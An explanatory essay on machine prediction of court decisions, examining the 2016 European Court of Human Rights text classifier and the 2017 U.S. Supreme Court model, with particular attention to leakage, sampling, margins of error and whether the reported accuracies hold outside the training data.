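# Machine Predictions of Court Decisions, 2016–2017, and Whether They Hold Outside the Training Data

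## How the two courts work and what predicting their decisions means

Legal judgment prediction uses statistics and machine learning to work out how a court will decide a case, or how it has decided one. Two studies made the field widely known. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) described a program that sorted that court's cases into violations and non-violations of human rights with 79% accuracy. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) reported a model that predicted 70% of the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions correctly. The European program counts words and phrases in published judgments. Instead of text, the Supreme Court model uses variables that legal experts have coded for each case, such as the area of law and the court the case came from.

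In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed that the law amounts to a prediction of what courts will do. Research on predicting decisions has been active since the late 1950s and has most often studied the U.S. Supreme Court, according to the literature review in *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody*. In 1963 Reed Lawlor surmised that computers would one day predict judicial decisions, provided that people first understood scientifically how law and facts influence judges. Studies from that period, including Kort's in 1957 and Nagel's in 1963, forecast judges' votes from factors other than text, such as the gravity of the crime or a judge's policy preferences. In 2015 Sim, Routledge and Smith improved forecasts of Supreme Court votes by adding the text of amicus briefs, in which outsiders offer the court their views on a case. Katz and colleagues' model follows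 the older approach of forecasting votes from factors other than text, while Aletras and colleagues presented theirs as the first systematic attempt to predict outcomes from text alone.

### From application to judgment in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that bound forty-seven states at the time of the 2016 study. Nearly all applicants are individuals. According to the court's notes for applicants, they must be personally affected by the breach, must have raised the same complaint in their national courts, up to the highest, and must lodge a complete application within four months of the final national decision.

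*Your application to the ECHR*, a pamphlet from the European Court of Human Rights, describes how the Court handles an application. A lawyer from the division that deals with the state concerned examines the file, and the Court assigns it to one of three formations. A single judge rejects clearly inadmissible applications. This decision is final, and the applicant can get no further information about it. A Committee of three judges takes repetitive cases, which raise an issue the Court has already settled several times. All other cases go to a Chamber of seven judges, which may refer a serious question of interpretation to the Grand Chamber of seventeen.

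Most applications end at the admissibility stage. Aletras and colleagues report that in 2015 single judges rejected or struck out some 78,700 applications, Committees about 4,100 and Chambers 900, compared with 891 judgments on the merits. One judgment can settle several applications, so these figures somewhat overstate the difference. Single judges need not give reasons, and their decisions leave no text for a program to analyse. The 2016 study therefore used only cases that had already passed the admissibility stage.

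If a Chamber does not throw the case out, the Court communicates it, meaning it notifies the government concerned and invites a reply. The document it sends, the communicated case, contains a summary of the facts as the applicant tells them and a list of questions. In a case against Hungary, communicated in June 2014, the Court asked whether cramped prison conditions had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment under Article 3 of the Convention. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues estimate in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021) that the Court communicates 15 to 20% of applications, often years before it decides them. The communicated case matters for prediction because it is a public text about the dispute that predates the outcome. However, the Court wrote it, and has already summarised the applicant's account and picked out the legal issue.

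After the Court communicates a case to the government, the parties usually have twelve weeks to try to reach a friendly settlement, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Apply to the Court*. If they fail, they exchange written observations. The Court rarely holds hearings, about thirty a year. It then rules on whether the state violated the Convention. It may award compensation, but it cannot overturn the national court's ruling.

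Rule 74 of the Court's own rules fixes what a judgment contains, and the resulting documents are so regular that a program can cut them up automatically. Aletras and colleagues worked with these parts:

- Procedure: the steps before the Court, from the lodging of the application to the judgment.
- Circumstances: the events behind the complaint and the proceedings in the national courts, in the Court's own words.
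- Relevant law: legal provisions other than the Convention's articles, mostly from the state's domestic law. Together with the Circumstances this makes up the part headed "The facts".
- Law: the parties' legal arguments and then the Court's reasoning, taken separately for each article that the applicant invokes.
- Operative provisions: the verdict, sometimes with an order on costs.

The court writes the whole judgment, including the Circumstances section, after deciding the case. It already knows the outcome when it describes the facts, and it publishes both together.

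### The U.S. Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court chooses its cases. A party that has lost in a lower court petitions the nine justices to review the ruling, and the Court takes the case if at least four of them want it. It accepts well under a hundred of the several thousand petitions it receives each year. The parties file written briefs, outsiders may add theirs, and the lawyers then argue the case before the justices, who question them. Afterwards the justices vote in private. A majority decides whether to affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling, one justice writes the opinion for that majority, and those who disagree may write dissents. If a seat is empty and the vote is tied, the lower court's ruling stands.

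Predicting Supreme Court decisions differs from predicting those in Strasbourg because the outcome, affirm or reverse, depends on nine individual votes, each on public record. Katz and colleagues therefore predict every justice's vote and classify the case as a reversal if most of the predicted votes favour one. The Supreme Court publishes most of the filings in its cases, so plenty of text written before the decision is available, but the 2017 model doesn't use it. The 2016 classifier relies on text, but the researchers had no access to the applications and briefs that the European Court had when it decided.

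### Training, testing and leakage

Both systems learn from past cases with known results. Suppose a city tribunal settles disputes between tenants and landlords over deposits, and a researcher has twelve of its written decisions. She labels each one "tenant won" or "tenant lost", which gives seven wins and five losses. She then uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new items to one of a few categories. She gives it eight of the decisions with their labels, the training set. The program counts n-grams, which are runs of one or more consecutive words, and gives each a weight based on whether it appears more in wins or in losses. "Dated photographs" appears mostly in wins and gets a positive weight, while "unpaid rent" appears mostly in losses and gets a negative one. Then she gives the program the other four decisions, the test set, without their labels.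 For each decision, it adds up the weights of the n-grams it finds and predicts the result from the total. If it predicts three of the four correctly, its accuracy is 75%.

Four cases are too few to give a reliable percentage. Cross-validation uses all twelve decisions for testing. The researcher splits them into three groups of four, trains on two groups, tests on the third, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. Scores of three, four and two out of four would total nine out of twelve, again 75%. To judge that figure, she needs a baseline, a simple rule that the classifier has to beat. Always predicting that the tenant wins requires no learning and is right in seven of the twelve cases, or 58%.

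Researchers often tune a program with cross-validation and then run a final test on cases they kept back, and the two scores can differ. *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts* (Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier trained to tell from the closing passage of a judgment whether the court had ordered an eviction. It scored 98% in cross-validation on 562 judgments and 92% on 350 others.

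Suppose the judge in the deposit tribunal writes up the facts after she has decided the case, and when tenants lose she tends to write that the tenant "failed to" provide something. The classifier will give "failed to" a heavy negative weight, and its score may rise to eleven out of twelve. That score is worthless to a tenant deciding whether to bring a claim, because she has only her own letter of complaint, which does not contain the phrase. This problem is called leakage, which means that information about the answer reaches the model in a form it would not have in real use. Cross-validation does not expose it here, because the phrase appears in all three groups.

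Real data can contain giveaways of this sort. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) lists some from its work on the UK Employment Tribunal. Some are blunt, such as a statement that a claim "succeeds" or "fails", and others are indirect, such as a remark that evidence was "not accepted". The data also had a second possible leak. One tribunal judgment settles two and a half claims on average, and if one claim from a dispute is in the training set and another is in the test set, the program has in effect already seen the test. The researchers therefore kept all the claims from each judgment in the same set.

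Splitting cases at random into training and test groups also allows a program to train on decisions from 2015 and then "predict" one from 2012. A chronological split, which uses earlier cases for training and later ones for testing, is closer to real use, where the program has to predict future decisions.

### Three tasks that share the name "prediction"

In machine learning, "prediction" means any guess at a hidden label, even if the event has already happened, but lawyers use it to mean a statement about what will happen. To separate these meanings, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols distinguished three tasks in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022).

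Outcome identification is finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment that states it. The European Court publishes each judgment with a data field that gives the outcome, so a program need only copy it. Identification can be useful elsewhere. Dutch courts, for example, word their verdicts freely, and a plain keyword search in the eviction study made errors on sentences saying that eviction was not necessary. But a program that reads the verdict is not predicting it, and *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) compares presenting such results as prediction to teaching to the test.

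Outcome-based categorisation also uses published judgments, but only the parts that do not state the verdict. The standard European example is the 2016 classifier by Aletras and colleagues, who removed the operative provisions and had the program sort cases by the remaining text, including the Circumstances section. This method can show which facts go with which results in a body of case law. Whether it helps predict undecided cases depends on how closely the Court's account of the facts resembles the material available before the decision.

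Outcome forecasting is predicting a court's decision using only information that existed before the court made it. JURI SAYS, a website built by a University of Groningen group, does this for the European Court using communicated cases. To predict each month's decisions, it trains on cases from before that month. COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, a review of the site from a Brussels research project on law and computing, notes that the summaries of communicated cases give the applicant's side but not the government's, and that most applications never have a summary. Outside Strasbourg, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a stricter method. The researchers drop every document filed on or after the date of the final disposition, split the cases chronologically, and make a new forecast at each filing, so a case with ten documents yields ten forecasts.

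Medvedeva and colleagues also count the 2017 Supreme Court model as forecasting because its variables are in principle available before the ruling, although the experts do their coding shortly after the case is over. Forecasting is uncommon. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found twelve with data suited to doing so. They note that a lawyer who wants to know the outcome of a decided case can read the judgment.

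### How the 2016 result reached the public

Little of this was clear to people who read about the 79% in the news. University College London announced that an artificial intelligence method had predicted the European Court's decisions. The web address of The Independent's story, reproduced in Medvedeva's slide deck *Legal technologies and their (potential) impact on legal practice* (2024), contains the words "ai-judge-robot". *Computer algorithm predicts most Strasbourg judgments* (2017), a post on the UK Human Rights Blog, which is run by a London barristers' chambers, called the accuracy "staggeringly high" and predicted that such tools would before long provide anything from in-house legal advice to final adjudication. It also quoted Nikolaos Aletras saying that the team did not see AI replacing judges or lawyers.

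One skeptical reader of the blog pointed out that a coin toss would get half of such cases right. Another wrote that the program had not predicted decisions but only inferred the outcome from the way the judgment presented the case, and that a real test would use actual applications. Aletras and colleagues had made much the same point in their paper, where they describe published judgments as stand-ins for applications they could not obtain and ask readers to bear this in mind. Yet as late as 2024, the article *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* left out this caveat and described a system that predicts what the Court will do with a new petition uploaded by a user.

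People deciding whether to spend years on a case would want such a system, because the Court's pamphlet warns applicants that it cannot tell them their chances. An applicant needs an accuracy figure that holds for an application written in her own words, which no judge has yet admitted and which future judges will decide. Each of these differences from the training cases is a distribution shift, and neither the 79% nor the 70% can be relied on in use until someone has measured accuracy under these shifts.

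## The 2016 text classifier for the European Court of Human Rights

The 79% accuracy is an average over three classifiers, one for each of three articles of the Convention. Aletras and colleagues used each classifier to predict, from the text of a judgment with its verdict removed, whether the Court found a violation of that article. How informative the average is depends on which cases they used and which parts of the judgments they gave the classifiers, and the published account has gaps on both points.

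### The 584 cases

Article 3 of the Convention prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, Article 6 guarantees a fair trial, and Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. The researchers chose these articles because they had the most cases that a program could collect automatically from HUDOC, the Court's public database. They kept only judgments in English. For each article, they took every case with the less common outcome and randomly selected an equal number with the more common one. This gave 250 cases under Article 3, 80 under Article 6 and 254 under Article 8, half of them violations. Random guessing on this sample therefore has an expected accuracy of 50%, which serves as the baseline, but the Court's real caseload is much less balanced.

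One of the paper's anonymous reviewers pointed out that 80 is a strangely small number of cases for Article 6. In comments published as PeerJ's *Review History* (2016), the reviewer reported that a basic HUDOC search for Article 6 cases in English found at least 900 without a violation. Adding an equal number with a violation would give a sample of at least 1,800. Aletras and colleagues revised the paper three times but never explained the gap, except to write that they used the data they "could automatically scrape". Presumably their program failed on most of the judgments. If it failed more often on some kinds of judgment, such as older ones with a different layout, the 80 are not a fair sample of Article 6 cases.

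### From a judgment to a row of numbers

The researchers cut the judgments into sections with text-matching rules and discarded the operative provisions. They converted the remaining text to lower case and deleted stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of" that carry little meaning by themselves. The standard list they used also contains "no", "not" and "did", so "the police did not investigate" and "the police did investigate" both become "police investigate".

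For each article, they then listed the 2,000 most common n-grams of one to four words. They represented each section of each judgment as a row of 2,000 numbers showing how often each n-gram occurs there, adjusted for the length of the text. This keeps word order only within an n-gram. They averaged the rows for the Circumstances and Relevant law sections to represent the part of the judgment headed "The facts", and the rows for all sections to represent the full judgment.

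With 2,000 numbers per case and at most 254 cases, a classifier can easily learn patterns that occur only by chance in its training set. The researchers therefore also tried a shorter description, based on groups of related n-grams that they called topics. They measured how similarly each pair of n-grams was distributed over the cases using the cosine, which is 1 when two n-grams occur in the same proportions in every case and 0 when they never occur in the same case. They then grouped the n-grams by spectral clustering, which treats them as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar n-grams, and divides the network so that links are strong within groups and weak between them. They chose 30 groups after trying numbers from 10 to 100. Each n-gram belongs to exactly one group, and 30 numbers describe each case, recording how often the n-grams of each topic occur in it.

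This procedure groups n-grams without using the meaning of the words. The researchers then looked at the most common n-grams in each group and named it. For example, they gave the name "Detention conditions" to a group that includes "prison", "detainee", "food", "visit" and "overcrowding".

### How the classifier decides

The classifier is a linear support vector machine. It gives every number in a case's row a weight, multiplies each number by its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant:

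score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b

The x's are the case's numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and m is 2,000 for n-grams or 30 for topics. A positive score means "violation" and a negative score means "no violation". Each case can be treated as a point in a space with m dimensions, where the weights and the constant set a flat boundary between the two predictions.

Many boundaries may separate the training cases equally well. A support vector machine picks the one that leaves the widest empty margin on either side, on the reasoning that a new case close to an old one should then land on the same side. In practice the two groups overlap, so the method tolerates some mistakes. Training looks for the weights and the constant that make this quantity as small as possible:

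½(w₁² + … + wₘ²) + C × (total error on the training cases)

Small weights correspond to a wide margin. A case adds no error if it lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin. Otherwise, its error grows with its distance from the margin's edge on the correct side. The setting C controls how heavily errors count. If C is very high, the classifier fits every training case as closely as it can, and if C is very low, it accepts errors on most of them.

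Suppose an Article 3 judgment contained this invented passage:

> The applicant was serving a twelve-year prison sentence. He shared a windowless cell with nine men. A prison doctor visited the cell and recorded an infection. The applicant appealed against his sentence.

After cleaning, the text reads "applicant serving twelve year sentence prison shared prison cell nine men cell window prison doctor visited cell recorded infection appealed sentence". It no longer shows that the cell had no window. To keep the sum short, this example uses five n-grams instead of 2,000, with made-up weights and a constant of −0.3.

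| N-gram | Count | Share of all counts | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prison | 3 | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| cell | 3 | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |
| prison cell | 1 | 0.1 | +4 | +0.4 |
| doctor | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| sentence | 2 | 0.2 | −5 | −1.0 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, and the constant lowers the score to 0.5, so the classifier predicts a violation. Now suppose the Court had described the applicant's appeals at greater length and used the word "sentence" ten more times. "Sentence" would then make up 12 of 20 counts, the score would fall to −2.4, and the classifier would predict no violation, even though conditions in the cell were the same. The prediction therefore depends on which topics the author of the text chose to write about at length.

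The arithmetic is the same for topics, and their real weights are available. Among the topics that Aletras and colleagues list for Article 3, "Detention conditions" has a weight of +11.70 and "Sentencing" has −17.40. The passage contains four words from the first ("prison" three times and "visited" once) and four from the second ("sentence" twice, "year" and "appealed" once each). Because the negative weight is larger, the score on these two topics alone favours no violation, even though the passage describes ten men in a windowless cell.

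### Tuning and testing

The researchers chose C and the number of topics using a different article's data, because choosing whatever works best on the test cases inflates the score. They used the Article 3 cases for Articles 6 and 8, and the Article 8 cases for Article 3. They then ran tenfold cross-validation on each article's cases, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations in every part.

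The classifier's design is sound for a small data set, but the researchers seem to have chosen the n-grams and topics using all the cases under each Convention article, including those they later tested on. That step did not use the case outcomes, so it probably raised the scores little, if at all.

### Accuracy by section of the judgment

Aletras and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each section, to find out which one best reveals the outcome. These are the shares of cases that each classified correctly:

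| Text used | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full judgment without the verdict | .70 | .82 | .72 | .75 |
| Procedure | .67 | .81 | .71 | .73 |
| Circumstances | .68 | .82 | .77 | .76 |
| Relevant law | .68 | .78 | .72 | .73 |
| Facts (Circumstances and Relevant law) | .70 | .80 | .68 | .73 |
| Law | .56 | .68 | .62 | .62 |
| Topics | .78 | .81 | .76 | .78 |
| Topics and Circumstances | .75 | .84 | .78 | .79 |

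The famous figure in the bottom row came out of peer review. The first version of the paper tested n-grams and topics separately, and a second reviewer, whose comments are also in the file published by PeerJ, asked why the researchers had not combined them. Without that request, the headline figure would have been 78%.

The average counts the three articles equally, although Article 6 has the highest scores and only a third as many cases as either of the others. Weighting by the number of cases gives 77.5% for both the bottom row and topics alone, so combining the two kinds of features no longer brings any gain. The Circumstances section drops from 76% to 74%.

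The figures also have wide margins of error. Under Article 6, each of the ten test parts holds eight cases, so one case moves that part's score by 12.5 percentage points. The researchers report a standard deviation across the ten parts of 11 points for their best Article 6 result and 10 points for Article 3. Treating each case as an independent trial gives a rough 95% margin of 8 points either way for the 84% on Article 6, 5 points for each of the other two articles, and a little under 4 for the 79% average. The data are therefore compatible with an average accuracy between 75% and 83%, before allowing for the fact that 79% is the best of several attempts on the same cases. The classifier clearly beats a coin toss, but most of the differences between rows are too small to mean much.

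Accuracy also does not distinguish missed violations from wrongly predicted ones, and Aletras and colleagues do not report how many of each there were. When a reviewer asked about the errors, they examined the misclassified cases and found that most were worded similarly to cases with the opposite result.

### Do facts outweigh law?

The classifier scored .76 on the Circumstances section and .62 on the Law section, which Aletras and colleagues called "some support" for the legal realist intuition about how judges decide. Legal formalists hold that judges decide cases by applying rules to facts, through deduction or some richer form of legal reasoning. Legal realists hold that the rules often leave the answer open, at least in the appeals that reach higher courts, and that judges respond mainly to the facts. If the Circumstances section represents the facts and the Law section represents legal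 reasons, the higher score for Circumstances seems to favour the realists.

The Law score cannot support that conclusion. The researchers note that 162 cases under Article 3, 52 under Article 6 and 146 under Article 8 have no Law section, which is 360 of the 584. They attribute this to cases that the Court declared inadmissible, which count as non-violations. But the balanced sample contains only 125, 40 and 127 non-violations under those articles. Even if none of these had a Law section, at least 37, 12 and 19 violations must lack one too, and inadmissibility cannot explain those.

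The scores make the explanation even less likely. Suppose all 125 non-violations under Article 3 did lack a Law section, along with 37 of the violations. A classifier could then answer "no violation" whenever the section was empty and "violation" otherwise, and it would be right in 213 of 250 cases, or 85%, without using any of the section's text. The same rule would score 85% on Article 6 and 93% on Article 8. The actual scores were 56% on Article 3, 68% on Article 6 and 62% on Article 8. Dropping the empty cases from the test would not make the explanation more plausible, because only violations would remain and any classifier would get them all right.

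The cases with an empty Law section must therefore include both outcomes. If they are split evenly, the classifier can only guess on them, and it can score at most about 68% on Articles 3 and 6 and 71% on Article 8, even if it gets every other case right. The reported scores for Law are no higher than this. The text-matching rules probably failed to find the missing sections, though this is an inference. The Court's rules require a judgment to give legal reasons, and the program could collect only 80 Article 6 cases, so it may well have missed headings too. It is odd that Law scored lowest, because the Court explains its decision in that section. If the rules did miss the text, the low score mainly reflects how often it was absent.

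Other rows of the table also fit badly with the realist reading. Aletras and colleagues describe the Procedure section as consisting of general details, such as the applicant's name or country of origin, and the course of the proceedings. It does not recount the events behind the complaint, yet it scores .73, against .76 for the Circumstances, a difference of about 18 cases in the full sample of 584. The Relevant law section also scores .73, so one kind of legal text does nearly as well as the facts.

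Even a methodologically sound result would not settle the argument between legal formalists and realists. If a formalist judge applied the same rule to every case, the decisions would still follow the facts closely, because only the facts would change. Aletras and colleagues concede that a sophisticated formalist could accommodate their findings. They also mention a selection effect. Before the Court gives judgment, national courts have ruled on the dispute and the Court has filtered out most applications, so the remaining cases may be the ones where the legal rules give no clear answer. The facts would matter more in such cases, and the pattern might not hold in lower courts. The reviewer with a legal background had asked for a much fuller account of the debate before any conclusion was drawn from the study, and Aletras and colleagues call the account in the published version "overtly simplified".

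### Which text the topics came from

The Circumstances section at least contains no legal reasoning. The topics supply a good part of the 79% accuracy, but Aletras and colleagues do not state which sections they used to build them. They write that they compared n-grams with "the case as the context", and according to slides from a 2018 talk on their work, each number reflects how often a topic's words appear "in the case". Both phrases suggest the full judgment, including the Law section.

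The second-strongest predictor of a violation under Article 8 is a topic made up of fragments such as "law democratic society", "prevention disorder crime" and "interest national security". These come from the text of Article 8, which lists the grounds on which a state may interfere with private life. The Relevant law section leaves out the Convention's own articles, so the Court would most naturally quote Article 8 in the Law section.

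Under Article 3, the topic weighted most heavily towards a violation (+13.50) includes the words "damage", "compensation", "pecuniary", "claimed" and "suffered". The researchers labelled it "Positive State Obligations", meaning a state's duty to protect people and to investigate abuse. The list also includes "civil", "ordered" and "quashed", so some of the words could come from the applicant's earlier lawsuit in a domestic court. But "pecuniary damage" is also the Court's usual phrase when it awards money to an applicant, which it does only after finding a violation. If the text included that passage, the classifier had access to a consequence of the verdict, which is a clear case of leakage. This is an inference from the word list that no source confirms.

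Some evidence suggests that any such leak was small. The n-gram classifier that used the full judgment, including any Law section, scored only 70% on Article 3, against 78% for topics. Many Law sections were missing, so phrases that gave away the outcome could have appeared in only some of the cases. Topics may have done better simply because 30 inputs are easier to learn from than 2,000.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning* (2023), class the whole study as outcome identification because the classifier was trained on parts of the judgment that did not exist before the decision. That label is fair for the table rows that include the Law section, and probably for the two that use topics. The Circumstances row is outcome-based categorisation. Its 76%, or 74% when every case counts equally, is the better figure to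 quote for how well the outcome can be inferred from the Court's account of the facts.

Some topics match what lawyers know about the Court's case law. Long prison sentences usually do not breach Article 3, as in the researchers' examples of *Kafkaris v. Cyprus* and *Hutchinson v. UK*, and "Sentencing" has the most negative weight in the published list. "Social policy" and "Migration cases" point towards no violation of Article 8, and the researchers connect the "Social policy" result with the wide discretion the Court leaves to states in that field. The researchers take these matches as proof that the method can find established trends without expert analysis.

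Other topics reflect habits of the Court that have little to do with the merits. One topic that predicts no violation of Article 3 includes words like "gendarmerie", "bullet" and "killing". The researchers explain that in those cases somebody had died, the main complaint was about the right to life under Article 2, and the Court rarely considered Article 3 separately. In *Buldan v. Turkey*, for example, the classifier correctly predicted no violation of Article 3, but that label did not mean that the state had treated anyone properly.

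Under Article 6, one of the strongest signs of a violation is a topic whose most common words are "court", "applicant", "article", "judgment", "case" and "law", along with the names of several months. Every judgment contains such words. The researchers labelled this topic "Enforcement of domestic judgments and reasonable time", as they did two others. The likely explanation is that complaints about slow proceedings produce short, formulaic judgments, in which standard words make up a larger share of the text. If so, the classifier recognises a type of document in which the Court usually finds a violation. Some topics also include geographical words. The words "ukraine" and "russian" appear in topics that indicate a violation, while "moscow" and "tula" appear in one about companies and property that indicates no violation.

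The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) reviewed the study in its 2018 charter on the use of artificial intelligence in courts. After examining the words with positive and negative weights, it concluded that the mechanism was "in no way comparable with legal reasoning". Aletras and colleagues had not claimed that it was, but the criticism applies to any attempt to read the weights as reasons. A weight reflects how a word and an outcome occurred together in a few hundred judgments, whether the word describes prison conditions, as "overcrowding" does, or not, as with "pecuniary".

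### What the researchers said about the limits

Some of the published paper's many warnings came out of peer review. In the first version, Aletras and colleagues wrote that they used only information available to the judges "before they make any comments or decisions". The legal reviewer objected that the people who write judgments already have a view of the case, and that the study showed at best a correlation between the result and the facts as the judgment describes them. In the final version, the researchers dropped the phrase and wrote that their approach could predict the outcomes of pending cases if judgments resemble applications and briefs closely enough. They added that this resemblance still needs more evidence.

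Their public statements were less guarded. In the university's announcement, *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), Aletras said that lawyers and judges would find the method useful for "rapidly identifying patterns in cases that lead to certain outcomes". "Lead to" suggests causes, which the study did not investigate. In their 2018 slides, the researchers criticise some earlier research for not always using data from before the decision, then describe the facts and legal argument in their own study as "textual information prior to the decision", the claim that the reviewer had got them to remove. A few slides later, they add the caveat that the texts are only summaries of the case, "theoretically unbiased".

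The same talk ends with a franker list of limitations than the paper has. Such models learn only correlations, including any biases in the data, and cannot identify causes. They do not understand language, and what they have learned may become outdated as data and legislation change. The talk therefore concludes that a human has to stay involved in any decision. It also names uses that the experiment had not tested, such as telling people whether they would have a chance in a lawsuit.

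In a later entry for a national research assessment, the University of Sheffield described the work of Aletras and colleagues as the first to predict judicial outcomes from "solely textual information describing the facts of a case". That description fits the Circumstances classifier but not the one that scored 79%. The entry also lists worldwide press coverage and an invitation to contribute to the charter in which CEPEJ criticised the study.

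### Attempts to reproduce the figures

The researchers put their data online as the *European Court of Human Rights Dataset*, a single 4.42-megabyte archive. Another group working on the same court could not reproduce the results. The group did not have the cases' application numbers, so it could not tell which judgments were in the samples, and nobody could rebuild the samples from the description because the researchers had drawn half of each at random. The group then applied the same methods to its own data, using as many cases as the original study and also more. Its scores were consistently lower than the published ones.

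Steging and colleagues offer a second comparison. As in the 2016 study, they trained a linear support vector machine on balanced samples and tested it with tenfold cross-validation, but they took its settings from a different study and used only the Procedure and Facts sections. On an older collection of 3,133 cases, their accuracy was 80% for Article 3, 81% for Article 6 and 71% for Article 8, a mean of 77%, which is close to the original result. They then ran the same program on a larger collection with cases up to 2022. It has about 1,030 Article 6 cases without a violation, compared with 40 in the data Aletras and colleagues used. Accuracy on this collection was 64.5% for Article 3, 77% for Article 6 and 68% for Article 8, a mean of 70%.

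Accuracy on Article 3 cases fell by almost 16 points between the two collections, although the program was the same and both collections were split evenly between outcomes. The drop is four times the margin of error of the 2016 average, and it came only from the choice of cases.

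## The 2017 model of the U.S. Supreme Court

The Supreme Court model uses coded variables instead of text, so no phrase in a judgment can reveal the outcome. Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman built the model and tested it term by term (a term is the Court's working year, which starts in October), always training it on earlier terms only. The European study had no such chronological split. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* reports that the model correctly predicted 70.2% of some 28,000 outcomes and 71.9% of the justices' votes between 1816 and 2015. But the modern Court reverses most of the rulings it reviews, so always predicting a reversal would usually be right too. The 70% figure means little without a comparison to the accuracy of that simple rule.

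### The contest of 2002

Katz and colleagues were extending an experiment on the term that began in October 2002. In that experiment, Martin, Quinn and colleagues had a statistical model and a panel of legal experts forecast every case pending that term. They posted all the forecasts on a public website before oral argument, so no forecast could be adjusted with hindsight. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the experiment, and the same team's *Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) gives a longer account.

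The model used six facts about each case:

- the federal appeals court, or circuit, that it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn the ruling
- the type of respondent, the party defending it
- whether the ruling under review was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The researchers derived classification trees from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. A classification tree is a chain of questions about a case that ends in a prediction. The first question in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree was whether the ruling under review was liberal or conservative. If it was liberal, the tree predicted a vote to reverse. Otherwise, further questions followed, including whether the ruling came from the Second Circuit, whose conservative rulings she tended to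 affirm.

These six facts are so coarse that they were the same for two different cases from that term, *Grutter v. Bollinger*, which concerned a law school that considered race when admitting students, and *Gratz v. Bollinger*, which concerned undergraduate admissions. The tree therefore predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both, but she did so only in *Gratz*.

The panel consisted of 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, 38 of whom had clerked for a justice. They forecast only cases in their own fields and could consult any source they liked. They made 171 forecasts for 68 cases and got 101 right (59.1%). The model got 51 of the 68 cases right (75.0%). The experts were slightly better at predicting individual votes, with 67.9% correct against the model's 66.7%.

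Martin and colleagues trace the difference to O'Connor, who sat near the middle of the Court and often held the deciding vote. The experts predicted her votes worse than any other justice's, and much worse than the model did. Mispredicting her vote could mean getting the outcome of the case wrong, while an error about a justice at either end of the Court usually affected only that one vote. The experts did better on narrow questions of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, on whether an employer could move a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

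The experts' 59.1% counts each forecast separately. When Martin and colleagues took the experts' majority view on each case, it was right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and undecided in 7. If the undecided cases had split like the others, the experts would have scored about 65%, and about one time in four, chance alone would produce a gap between them and the model at least as large as the one observed. With only 68 cases, the model's 75% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The team warned that another term and another group of experts might give a different result.

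### The coded variables

The contest model worked only for the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005. Katz and colleagues wanted a model that would work for any term and any set of justices. Their data come from the Supreme Court Database, which the political scientist Harold Spaeth started and which now goes back to 1791. Its coders record up to 240 variables per case, including the legal issue, which has 384 possible values.

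The model's table has one row for each justice in each case, which makes 249,793 rows by 2015. Katz and colleagues began with about fifteen of the database's variables, such as the justice, the month of argument, the parties, the court below and the reason the Court gave for taking the case. They gave each category its own column of 1s and 0s, so the reason for taking the case, which has 13 categories, fills 13 columns. These columns make up most of the table's 1,501.

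They then grouped more than 130 lower courts into 16 categories, mainly by circuit. They also calculated how often each justice had voted to reverse, how often the justice had dissented, and how liberal or conservative the justice's past votes had been, and compared these figures with those for the whole Court. The model's only information about a justice's views comes from this voting record. They also added a column that measures how far a justice's usual direction is from that of the ruling under review. Its value is large when a liberal justice reviews a conservative ruling and small when a conservative justice does.

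Some of the original variables have a smaller version of the European problem. The database's coders assign the area of law after the ruling, whereas Martin and colleagues had to take it from the petitioner's brief in 2002 because no ruling existed yet. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, who use the same database in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees* (2019), see no way the timing would change the coding. It might when the justices take a case about a constitutional right and then decide it on a procedural point. A coder who has read the opinion could file such a case under procedure, and procedure cases may have their own pattern of outcomes.

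### How a random forest votes

A single tree that can choose among 1,501 columns will fit many chance patterns in its training cases. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging many trees. For each tree, the program draws a random sample of the training rows, and at each branch point it considers only a random selection of columns. It picks the question about those columns that best separates the different votes, then repeats this within each branch. Because the trees are built from different rows and columns, they make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them out.

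Suppose five trees estimate the probability that one justice will vote to reverse at 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. The average is 0.58, so the forest predicts a vote to reverse. The program does this for every justice and then counts the predicted votes, leaving out a third category, "other", for votes such as recusals. If the program predicts a 5–4 reversal and the justices reverse unanimously, it gets the case right but four of the nine votes wrong. A forecaster can therefore do better on cases than on votes, as the model did in 2002.

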